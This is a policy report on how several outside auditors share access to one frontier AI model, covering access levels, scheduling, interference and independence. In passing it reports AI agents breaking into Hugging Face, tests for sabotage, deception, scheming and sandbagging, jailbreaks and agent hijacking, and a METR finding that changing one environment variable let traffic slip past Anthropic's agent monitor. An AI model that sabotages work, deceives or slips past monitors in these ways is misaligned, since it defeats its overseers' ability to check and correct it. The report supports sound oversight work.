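# Several auditors, one frontier AI model: access rights, interference and independence

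## How several auditors come to share one model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies build them. Before a company releases such a model, and sometimes afterwards, outside organisations test it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing pathogens, for safeguards that fail, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. An auditor is any outside body that examines a developer's model or practices, and an evaluator is an auditor that mainly runs tests on the model. The model usually stays on the developer's computers. Auditors reach it over a network during an access window, the period in which they may use it, and the windows of several auditors often overlap.

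### Who tests, and what they test

Two of the auditors are government institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for abilities that bear on national security, mainly in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. It has also attacked finished products, and in 2025 a CAISI team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attack that combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent worked about half the time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests safeguards against biological misuse and works on alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers and users intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated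 AI company to check whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

Most of the others are nonprofits and small firms, each with one speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for giving AI agents long software tasks. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio looks for biological risk. Irregular, a security company, gives models offensive hacking challenges. Transluce, a research nonprofit, studies model behaviour and developers' own tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

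OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how many auditors can work on one model. A system card is the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, and this one describes the following outside work.

| Auditor | What it tested on Astra | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Out-of-scope attacks in simulated hacking tasks; sabotage of safety research; how readable and controllable the model's reasoning is | Raw reasoning text, in a limited testing time |
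| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six environments | Near-final version with visible reasoning, for three days, two of them at high throughput |
| SecureBio | Biology knowledge, multi-step biology tasks, refusals | A pre-release version, a version without biology safeguards, and two safeguarded ones |
| Irregular | Three sets of offensive hacking challenges | Sandboxes without public internet access |
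| Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads | A version with safeguards on |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past the safeguards | A testing interface that showed which safeguard stage had blocked a request |

The card names five organisations and also mentions four red-teaming firms without naming them. Some or all of those firms may be among the five, so the table includes between five and nine separate testers.

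Outside testing was much rarer in the first half of 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release, but developers mostly invited individual experts to probe a model for some hours each. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there were still no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024. As far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had access to little beyond inputs and outputs. That February, Google gave several outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn down its safety filters. Two years later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had separate sections on tests by UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Astra followed in September 2026 with the list above, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four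 assessors, including METR and Apollo, for work with its internal models and systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, 2026). Developers still do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house.

The windows overlap because auditors want to test something close to what the public will get, and that version exists only shortly before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed on five business days with Astra, cut down its plans to fit, and ended up with four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions that SecureBio and several other evaluators have adopted. Scheduling the auditors one after another would either delay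 the release or give each of them even less time.

### Kinds of access

Two auditors with the same window may still be able to do very different things. Casper and colleagues sort access by how much of the system an auditor can reach:

- Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs. It is enough for question sets and for attacks that a person writes by hand.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, for example the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
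- White-box access opens everything: the weights (the numbers that training has fixed), the activations (the values the network computes while it works on an input) and the gradients (how the output would shift with small changes to the input or weights). An auditor can then compute attacks instead of guessing them, study the mechanism behind a behaviour, or train the model further to bring out dormant abilities.
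- Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

A proposed compromise, "de facto white-box" access, lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. It is meant to address the developer's main worry about deep access, that the weights will leak. Proposals for European rules also sort access into levels.

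They argue against relying on black-box access partly because there are far too many possible inputs to search, and partly because an outsider cannot tell the model apart from the filters around it, for example whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. The Astra red-teamers' interface partly solved this second problem by reporting where a block had occurred. They therefore had little access to the model's internals, but considerably better access than an ordinary customer.

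Auditors' access can differ in which version and configuration of the model they test, as well as in depth. A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights, and a checkpoint is a snapshot that the developer saves during training. The configuration is the snapshot together with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), safeguards, tools and serving settings. Two auditors can test the same snapshot in different configurations and get different scores, even if neither makes a mistake. Access can also affect which models an auditor uses for comparison. Apollo compared how often Astra remarked that it was being tested with the rate for the older GPT-5.5, because Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

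Developers make reduced-safeguard variants because refusals make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and it scored 63%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. The true score is somewhere in between, so the test can't show whether Astra reaches the experts' consensus score of 80%, which OpenAI uses as its warning line. Testing a variant with the refusals or misuse filters switched off narrows that range. But developers are most worried about these variants leaking, so they give fewer auditors access to them.

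An embedded assessment gives outsiders a view of the company more than a deeper view of the model. They work inside the developer's systems, with access to staff and internal records. NPR described the consulting firm Accenture's September 2026 agreement with Anthropic, which promises employee-like access, as the first of its kind. There was a smaller exercise earlier, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An assessment like this puts little load on the model service, but it takes up the time of people who know the systems.

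### From the harness to the score

Suppose a developer gives three auditors ten working days with one unreleased model. Auditor A has the model carry out software tasks that take hours each. Auditor B attacks the safeguards with thousands of short hostile prompts. Auditor C asks biology questions, many of them unpublished, and puts some of them to a variant with reduced safeguards. The rest of the discussion will return to this example, which is invented, though each part resembles work that real auditors do.

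An example request from auditor A starts in A's harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a task loop. The harness opens a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) containing a faulty program, writes a prompt with the task and a list of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the developer with an account key. Up to this point, A shares nothing with B or C.

The request usually arrives at a shared endpoint, a model service that answers several users from the same hardware. A gateway checks the key, looks up which snapshot and configuration A may use, and counts the request against a quota, the number of requests or tokens (word fragments) allowed in a given time. Sometimes A has its own quota. But if the developer has set one limit for all outside testers, B's thousands of prompts count toward it too, and A's harness may get an error and have to wait.

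The safeguards come next. On Astra, a fast classifier checks whether the content touches biology or hacking, and a slower model reviews whatever the classifier flags. OpenAI can also apply a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, so the answer can depend on which account sends the request. An auditor has to ask whether the developer exempts its testers from this.

The request then waits for a processor. Serving software commonly processes waiting requests together in batches, so A's prompt may run on the same chips as one of B's. A and B also share the snapshot. If the developer replaces it with a newer checkpoint on day six, A's later tasks run on a different model from its earlier ones, and so do C's questions if C was using the same version.

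The answer may pass through more filters on the way back, and the developer may replace the model's raw reasoning with a summary. This step can go wrong even when nobody interferes. UK AISI found that the interface failed to return up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries on long simulated hacking runs.

A's harness reads the answer, which is probably a command, runs it in the sandbox and sends the result back as the next request. A long task repeats this loop many times. If the sandbox has an internet connection, the model can download packages or post to a public site, so A also shares the internet with B and C. Auditors handle this differently. Irregular kept its sandboxes off the public internet. In its simulated attack tests on Astra, UK AISI had other language models make up every tool's replies. When the loop ends, a grader scores the run. The grader may be a set of program tests or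 another AI model, and a grader model on the same endpoint also uses quota.

All along, the auditors share the developer's staff, who issue keys, repair outages, answer questions about the configuration and deal with findings. The last of these can feed back into the tests. OpenAI asked Astra's red-teamers to submit their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix the weaknesses, and it kept a rapid repair process going throughout the testing period. In the invented case, a successful attack by B on day three could therefore mean different safeguards for A on day four. (That is an inference from how the process works and not a reported event.)

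### Interference and independence

One auditor's work can harm another's in two main ways, blocking and degradation. Blocking happens when one auditor's use, demand or incident delays or ends another's access. For example, auditor B might use up the shared quota, or auditor A's agent might escape its sandbox and lead the developer to shut down the service for everyone. Degradation leaves the other auditor's access in place but makes its results less accurate or less comparable. Auditors notice blocking at once, but degradation can affect a published score without anyone noticing. The same slow response can cause either problem, depending on the test harness. If A's harness waits and tries again, A loses time. If it counts a timeout as a failed task, A's results understate the model's performance. Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when material from one test reaches the model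 or environment used in another.

Neither term covers every problem auditors face. SecureBio's lost day with Astra would count as blocking only if another auditor had caused it, and nothing in NPR's account suggests that. Many of the constraints on auditors come from the developer's release schedule and would exist even if each auditor worked alone.

"Independent" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is independence from the developer, which concerns money, selection and control over what the auditor publishes. METR takes no payment from AI companies but, as NPR reported, it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose tools it promotes to other firms.

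Independence among auditors depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Astra, for example, scored 56% when OpenAI ran 322 virology questions from SecureBio, and 58% when SecureBio ran what appears to be the same set, leaving out the questions the model refused. The similar scores suggest that both parties ran the test properly, but they are very little evidence that the questions measure useful laboratory skill. If the questions don't, both scores mislead in the same direction. Two auditors with no ties to the developer can still share a question set, a grader or a faulty snapshot, while two contractors on its payroll can use entirely different methods.

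There are three main views on who should manage this sharing. The first is that the developer should allocate access, since it runs the systems, knows their limits and is responsible for their security. The second is that several auditors should have guaranteed access that the developer cannot refuse or cut short at will. The third is that a common body should coordinate the auditors, deciding who tests which version, when and with what resources.

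## The case for letting the developer allocate access

Developers already allocate access, more or less. The company that built the model picks the auditors, agrees with each of them what to test, and decides when they start and which version they get. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how the company runs its outside red-teaming campaigns. It defines the scope, selects the testers, decides which models they can use and settles the format of their final reports.

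The case for letting the developer keep allocating access is mostly practical, since someone has to decide which auditors get what access to every model, often within a couple of weeks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report on how member companies use outside assessors, sets out the developers' reasoning at length. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report describes practices that members use or have considered, and the Forum says it does not intend to prescribe standards. The report is therefore good evidence of how developers think about access, but it doesn't test whether their way works better than another.

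The Forum says outside assessment has three functions. Confirmation means checking the tests the developer has already run. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or capacity it lacks. Assessors need different access for each function.

| Function | Method | What the assessor does | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
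| Confirmation | Replication | Runs the developer's key tests again | A near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure what they claim to measure | Test designs and the reasons for them, preferably early |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Follows the argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe | Risk analyses, test evidence and decision thresholds |
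| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Applies its own methods | A representative version, perhaps also one with limited safety training |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Tries to get past the safeguards | A version with representative safeguards and a list of known weaknesses |
| Supplementation | Expert help | Designs tests for the developer's own use | Close contact with the internal teams |

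Methodology and holistic reviews rely mainly on documents, so a developer can add more of these reviewers without putting any load on the model service. They still take up staff time, however.

Under the Forum's rule, developers bring assessors in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", allowing for the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. For a model far from a danger threshold (a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires extra protection), targeted confirmation may be enough. A model near or past the threshold might warrant robustness testing as well. Methodology reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change its tests. Open-ended assessments are most useful on a version that has launched or is about to, because an earlier one may have quirks that never reach the public. In every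 case, assessors should get the minimum information they need, and should show that they can protect it before they receive it.

This scale is circular because the developer's own tests determine how far the model seems to be from a threshold. If those tests understate the model's abilities, the developer will also order too little outside checking when it would have helped most.

The Forum offers much less on several assessors working at once. It set no rule for dividing a window, a quota or a set of model versions among them, and only three of its remarks are relevant. First, developers can tell adversarial testers about known weaknesses to save them redundant effort. Second, confidence in the model's safety should rise when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. Third, the Forum lists coordination among developers, assessors and policymakers, including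 stable funding and rules for sharing findings, as continuing work. Telling testers about known weaknesses reduces overlap in their work, but independent parties need some overlap to reach similar conclusions. The Forum left each developer to decide how much overlap there should be.

### How OpenAI organises outside testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a working version of this approach, with three forms of collaboration.

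In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to one ability or risk and reaches its own assessment. OpenAI has supported such work on early checkpoints since GPT-4. Its example is GPT-5, the flagship model of August 2025, for which it coordinated a set of assessments divided by risk area:

- long-horizon autonomy, meaning how much extended work the model can carry through alone
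- scheming, deception and attempts to subvert oversight
- whether the model can plan workable laboratory experiments
- offensive hacking

METR measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. SecureBio contributed a virology test, and Irregular published its own assessment of GPT-5. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, but OpenAI's post mentions only Apollo's earlier report on the model o1. Mostly the same testers had worked on previous models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that its outside testers were the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and a firm called Pattern Labs (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

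Access to GPT-5 varied with the task. Groups that tested hacking and biology got versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to look for scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). OpenAI also shared some of its own results and, where an auditor needed it, agreed not to keep the auditor's data. The four areas hardly overlap, so OpenAI could limit each sensitive form of access to the groups that had a use for it. The drawback is that the verdict on an area may depend on one outside group's methods, with nobody else in a position to notice what those methods miss.

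OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious user could train it further until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI tried to do this itself, at considerable expense, and then asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Over several weeks it gave them records of the test runs and details of the training, and they returned structured recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. OpenAI published a list of those it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

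In the remaining form, subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own work. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of biology experts devised their own scenarios and ran them from start to finish on a variant that answers any request, however harmful. They then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether its claims about novices held up in realistic work, which a fixed question set can't easily show.

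The terms are similar across these arrangements. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. It reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

### Why the developer might be the right party to choose

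In the invented case of auditors A, B and C, only the developer knows that a new checkpoint will arrive on day six, or that its engineers are about to close the hole that B found on day three. It can schedule A's long tasks before the switch and ask B to delay its heaviest runs until A has finished. An outsider could draw up the same plan only if the developer promptly shared all of this information. The developer therefore has a strong claim to run the timetable, but a weaker one to choose the auditors, because knowing when a checkpoint will change doesn't show which auditors are competent.

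Security bears more directly on the choice of auditors. If weights or a reduced-safeguard variant leak, the developer loses its property and probably much of its customers' trust, so it has a strong reason to check an auditor's precautions before granting access. After incidents at two outside testing partners, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees scope and assesses requests for lowered safeguards. But if a dangerous model reaches the public because nobody tested it properly, much of the harm falls on other people, whereas the developer itself bears the losses from a delayed launch. A company that weighs only its own losses will probably be stricter about leaks, and more relaxed about missed dangers, than the public would like.

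Letting the developer allocate access can also prevent duplicated work. Few organisations can do this kind of testing well, as the Forum observed, and experts who combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as virology are scarcer still. When SecureBio has four days with a model, it makes little sense for another group to spend four days on the same questions by accident. The gpt-oss review best supports the developer's case. According to OpenAI, the experiments needed infrastructure that few bodies outside the major AI companies have, so an outside repetition would probably have been weaker than the original, while criticism of the original improved it. Still, a second test can be worthwhile if it is planned, and the Forum itself recommends replication for results that are surprising or close to a threshold, because a second team often finds coding mistakes or finds that small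 changes of wording alter the score.

A single allocator can also match access to need. Under OpenAI's default, assessors get models intended for release, and they get deeper access when the evaluation requires it. This limits how many people can use the riskiest variants. But auditors often learn what access they need only after they notice something unexpected. They then have to persuade the developer that the need is genuine, and the developer may have a stake in what they find.

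Defenders can add that the field is young and has no settled technical standards for these evaluations. The Forum expects outside testing to develop alongside the developers' own. A law that fixed access rights today could lock in methods that turn out to be poor. This is a reasonable argument for flexible rules, but a less convincing one for letting the developer alone decide access.

### The White House accord

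On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gives this view its present political form. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the wording reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories promised four layers of checks:

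1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

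Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

A company can keep this promise with one auditor. That auditor's task is also narrower than most of the outside work on GPT-5 or Astra, since the auditor is checking whether the company's controls operate as intended. In the Forum's terms, this is closer to confirmation than to robustness, and an auditor could finish it without attacking the model.

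After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company may therefore choose its auditor up to a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably check.

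The government has kept only a modest role for itself. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. A separate framework for vetting models before release is optional for companies, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it. The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops.

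### The party under examination controls the examination

Critics of this arrangement object that a developer can shape the result without lying. It can invite a sympathetic auditor, agree on a scope that avoids a known weakness, or grant access too late for a difficult test. Readers of the system card then see only the auditors who were given access and the tests they had time to run.

GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, shows how this can matter even if everyone acts in good faith. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, which defeats the model's safeguards across the board, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI announced that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed the final configuration, but UK AISI could not properly test that configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only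 OpenAI's word for the model's safety, though it also had the word of testers OpenAI had engaged. That is better than nothing but well short of a check by UK AISI, which had found the flaw.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the complaint more generally, arguing that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. Most of the work on Astra was done in windows of a few days and looks closer to the bottom of that scale.

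Defenders can fairly point out that auditors whom OpenAI let in have found and reported embarrassing problems, including the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI also wants assessments to disclose more. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it says they increasingly need to state which system the auditor tested, what tools, harness, methods and resources the auditor used, and how the auditor checked the results. A reader with that information could spot a narrow scope or an inadequate budget. But it can't reveal tests that the developer never allowed, and both of these examples came from government institutes, which don't depend on OpenAI for their income.

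How much control the developer should keep depends on empirical questions about auditing. If one auditor's traffic changes another's results, someone who knows the current state of the servers has to schedule them, and the developer is the natural candidate. If one auditor's accident can make the others lose access, the case for a short, carefully chosen list is stronger. Evidence that auditors with different methods find different flaws would count against giving each risk area to a single group, as OpenAI seems largely to have done with GPT-5. Developer control would be hardest to defend if auditors test or publish less because they need the developer to invite them back, since efficient scheduling would do little to make up for that.

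## The case for guaranteed access for several auditors

An auditor who works by invitation has to accept the developer's terms or go without access. Supporters of guaranteed access argue that a qualified auditor should have stated minimum terms, which fix how deeply it can examine the model, which documents it sees and how many days it has. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance lets a developer bring in assessors where it thinks this appropriate, whereas guaranteed access would require it to admit more than one.

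The argument starts from the developer's power to pick a sympathetic auditor. Only open entry would remove that power, by letting anyone who met published criteria test the model. Most of the concrete proposals would still let the developer pick the auditor but would require it to provide at least a minimum level of access. Even that would strengthen evaluators' position, since they currently have no uniform rules to cite and, as NPR reported, much less power than the companies they assess.

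### What the minimum would contain

A promise of "appropriate" access is of little use unless it specifies what that access includes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) attempts to specify this in detail. It treats access to the model, information about it and time with it separately, because an auditor can have plenty of one and hardly any of another.

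Access to the model itself can be graded on a scale from black-box to white-box, with different methods available at each point. A developer can also disclose a minimal, substantial or comprehensive amount of information about the training data, the deployment configuration, its own tests and its safety measures. For the developer's tests, minimal disclosure is a bare assertion, such as OpenAI's confirmation to METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Comprehensive disclosure means full reports and transcripts, which would let an auditor see whether the internal tests were too weak to find anything.

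Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks mostly find obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. That seems right, though the evidence is mainly evaluators' own accounts of working to short deadlines. Charnock and colleagues then combine the three aspects of access into Access Levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
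|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, training checkpoints, reduced-safeguard variants, raw reasoning, a switch for the safety classifiers | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt and tools, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of the filters | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the auditor's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, classifier responses | All of AL1, plus tool configurations, serving settings, detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
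| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, full access to the classifiers, further training towards a goal the auditor sets | All of AL2, plus detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels differ mainly in depth of access, with very little difference in its length. Even AL1 is well beyond what many auditors have had. Apollo and UK AISI got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible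 for developers.

Deeper access can also reduce the load on a shared service. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time. An auditor with black-box access has to estimate that rate by asking the question repeatedly. After 100 tries the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a margin of roughly 9 points either way. An auditor who can read the probability of each answer gets the figure from one request. This doesn't work for long tasks, or where the model reasons at length before answering. In the invented case, auditor C could use this access to ask its biology questions with a small fraction of the traffic.

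Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can give auditors little time can partly make up for it with deeper access or more information. They don't think time, access and information are fully interchangeable. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outside, however many documents the auditor has.

They worry most that access will lead to leaks. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a variant with reduced safeguards could help someone plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They propose accounts that expire, logs of each person's activity, and interfaces that never release the weights, most of which are standard in other industries. They expect these to be enough, which is plausible for AL2 but untested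 for AL3.

### What the EU Code requires

The taxonomy takes the word "appropriate" from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document that sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Unlike the Act, which is law, the Code is voluntary, and its commitments apply to the companies that sign it.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's chapter on safety and security places a general duty on signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". "Evaluators" is plural, but the wording sets no number, and one organisation that sends two people might satisfy it. The duty also gives no particular evaluator a right of access. A well-qualified group that the developer passes over could cite the rule in a complaint, but couldn't use it to demand access to a model.

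The Code is more specific about working conditions. Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. It also has signatories give evaluation teams past test results, training data and the system prompt, where these suit the risk and the method. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations to establish whether safeguards work and whether someone can get around them. For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators access to the model's reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the security risk is about the same. They also match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to its "more innovative" methods. All of this is their interpretation, and they accept that others could read the Code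 differently.

"Adequately qualified" also needs defining. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to expect, and presented the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Whoever sets those criteria will strongly influence how many auditors can compete for an access window. The Commission also has separate powers to evaluate models itself, which its draft rules would extend to weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

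Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. One auditor is enough to meet this statutory duty, and the developer hires that auditor itself.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also set out their own terms in AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published in 2025. Its condition on technical access, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the minimum depends on what is being evaluated. For example, an auditor testing whether customers could retrain a model for harmful purposes should be able to retrain it, and AEF-1 recommends this access where the developer offers retraining to users. It also recommends that evaluators receive,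 where relevant, system prompts, details of the training process and data, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities.

AEF-1 also sets conditions on independence. These include a check on evaluators' employment and a requirement to disclose when a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers these conditions far too weak. He points out that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He also objects that the standard can't address the use of future access as leverage over current evaluations.

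That last objection is serious for a voluntary standard, but it supports guaranteed access. An auditor has much less to lose by being blunt if it will get access to the next model whatever it writes about this one. AEF-1 can't guarantee such access, because it binds only those who adopt it. SecureBio had adopted the standard and still got only four days with Astra. It could have refused, but then it would not have tested the model at all.

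### Working inside the company

The fullest version of guaranteed access places auditors inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the research centre GovAI, would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. The comparable employees would be the developer's own risk assessors for some tasks and a senior alignment researcher for others. Evaluators could test monitoring systems directly, interview staff and read incident reports, then compare the evidence from each source.

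The rule for refusals is probably the most useful part. The developer grants requests for relevant information by default, and if it refuses one, it must give the auditor a specific reason. This would reverse the current practice, in which an auditor who finds something unexpected has to justify asking for more.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be present continuously, because internal models and safeguards change too fast for yearly visits. They cite US nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident inspectors, and the largest US banks, where federal examiners are permanently on site. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive details, but not findings just because it disliked them. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and serious unresolved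 problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

The proposal is cautious about the number of auditors, and would bring in several organisations where the work demands more expertise than one has. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further and asks every frontier company to embed multiple organisations across the main risk areas. It also asks companies to let evaluators say publicly where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff. Readers could then compare the conclusions of several evaluators, which a single auditor can't offer and which is unlikely to happen unless the developer plans for it.

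In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. METR found that changing one environment variable (a setting a program reads from the environment it runs in) changed the label, so the monitor would probably miss the traffic. METR thought the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in under 24 hours.

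This is decent evidence that an outsider with inside access can find things an outsider with an account key would miss, but it comes from one person examining part of one system at one company. Anthropic and METR had only a tentative plan for a follow-up, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix something.

The investigation at OpenAI in July and August, by METR and Redwood Research, was more restricted. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI and the evaluators had planned two days on site. The total reached six only because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to clear up problems with earlier drafts. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed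 description of the scope and terms.

Employee-level access would have changed several of these things, if the developer had honoured it. The evaluators could have asked for the model and received either access or a reason for refusal, and they wouldn't have needed OpenAI's goodwill to return. But neither pilot tested how such access would work with several auditors. METR worked alone at Anthropic and as part of a joint team at OpenAI, so nobody learned what happens when two separate organisations need the same engineer at the same time. The agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November may provide the first real evidence.

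A right of access doesn't remove every problem with deep scrutiny. A company that volunteers for it takes on legal and reputational risks that less willing competitors avoid, which is a reason to bind all of them. Evaluators are also short of staff, and Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to fall more heavily on them than on developers. Someone stationed permanently at one company isn't available to test another company's model before its release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Guaranteed access directly addresses only the first of these problems.

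### Researchers whom nobody invited

Most people who find faults in AI systems have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, and testing it properly may break its terms of use. A safe harbour protects them. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research, and in a technical one, it promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. Longpre and colleagues proposed both in 2024.

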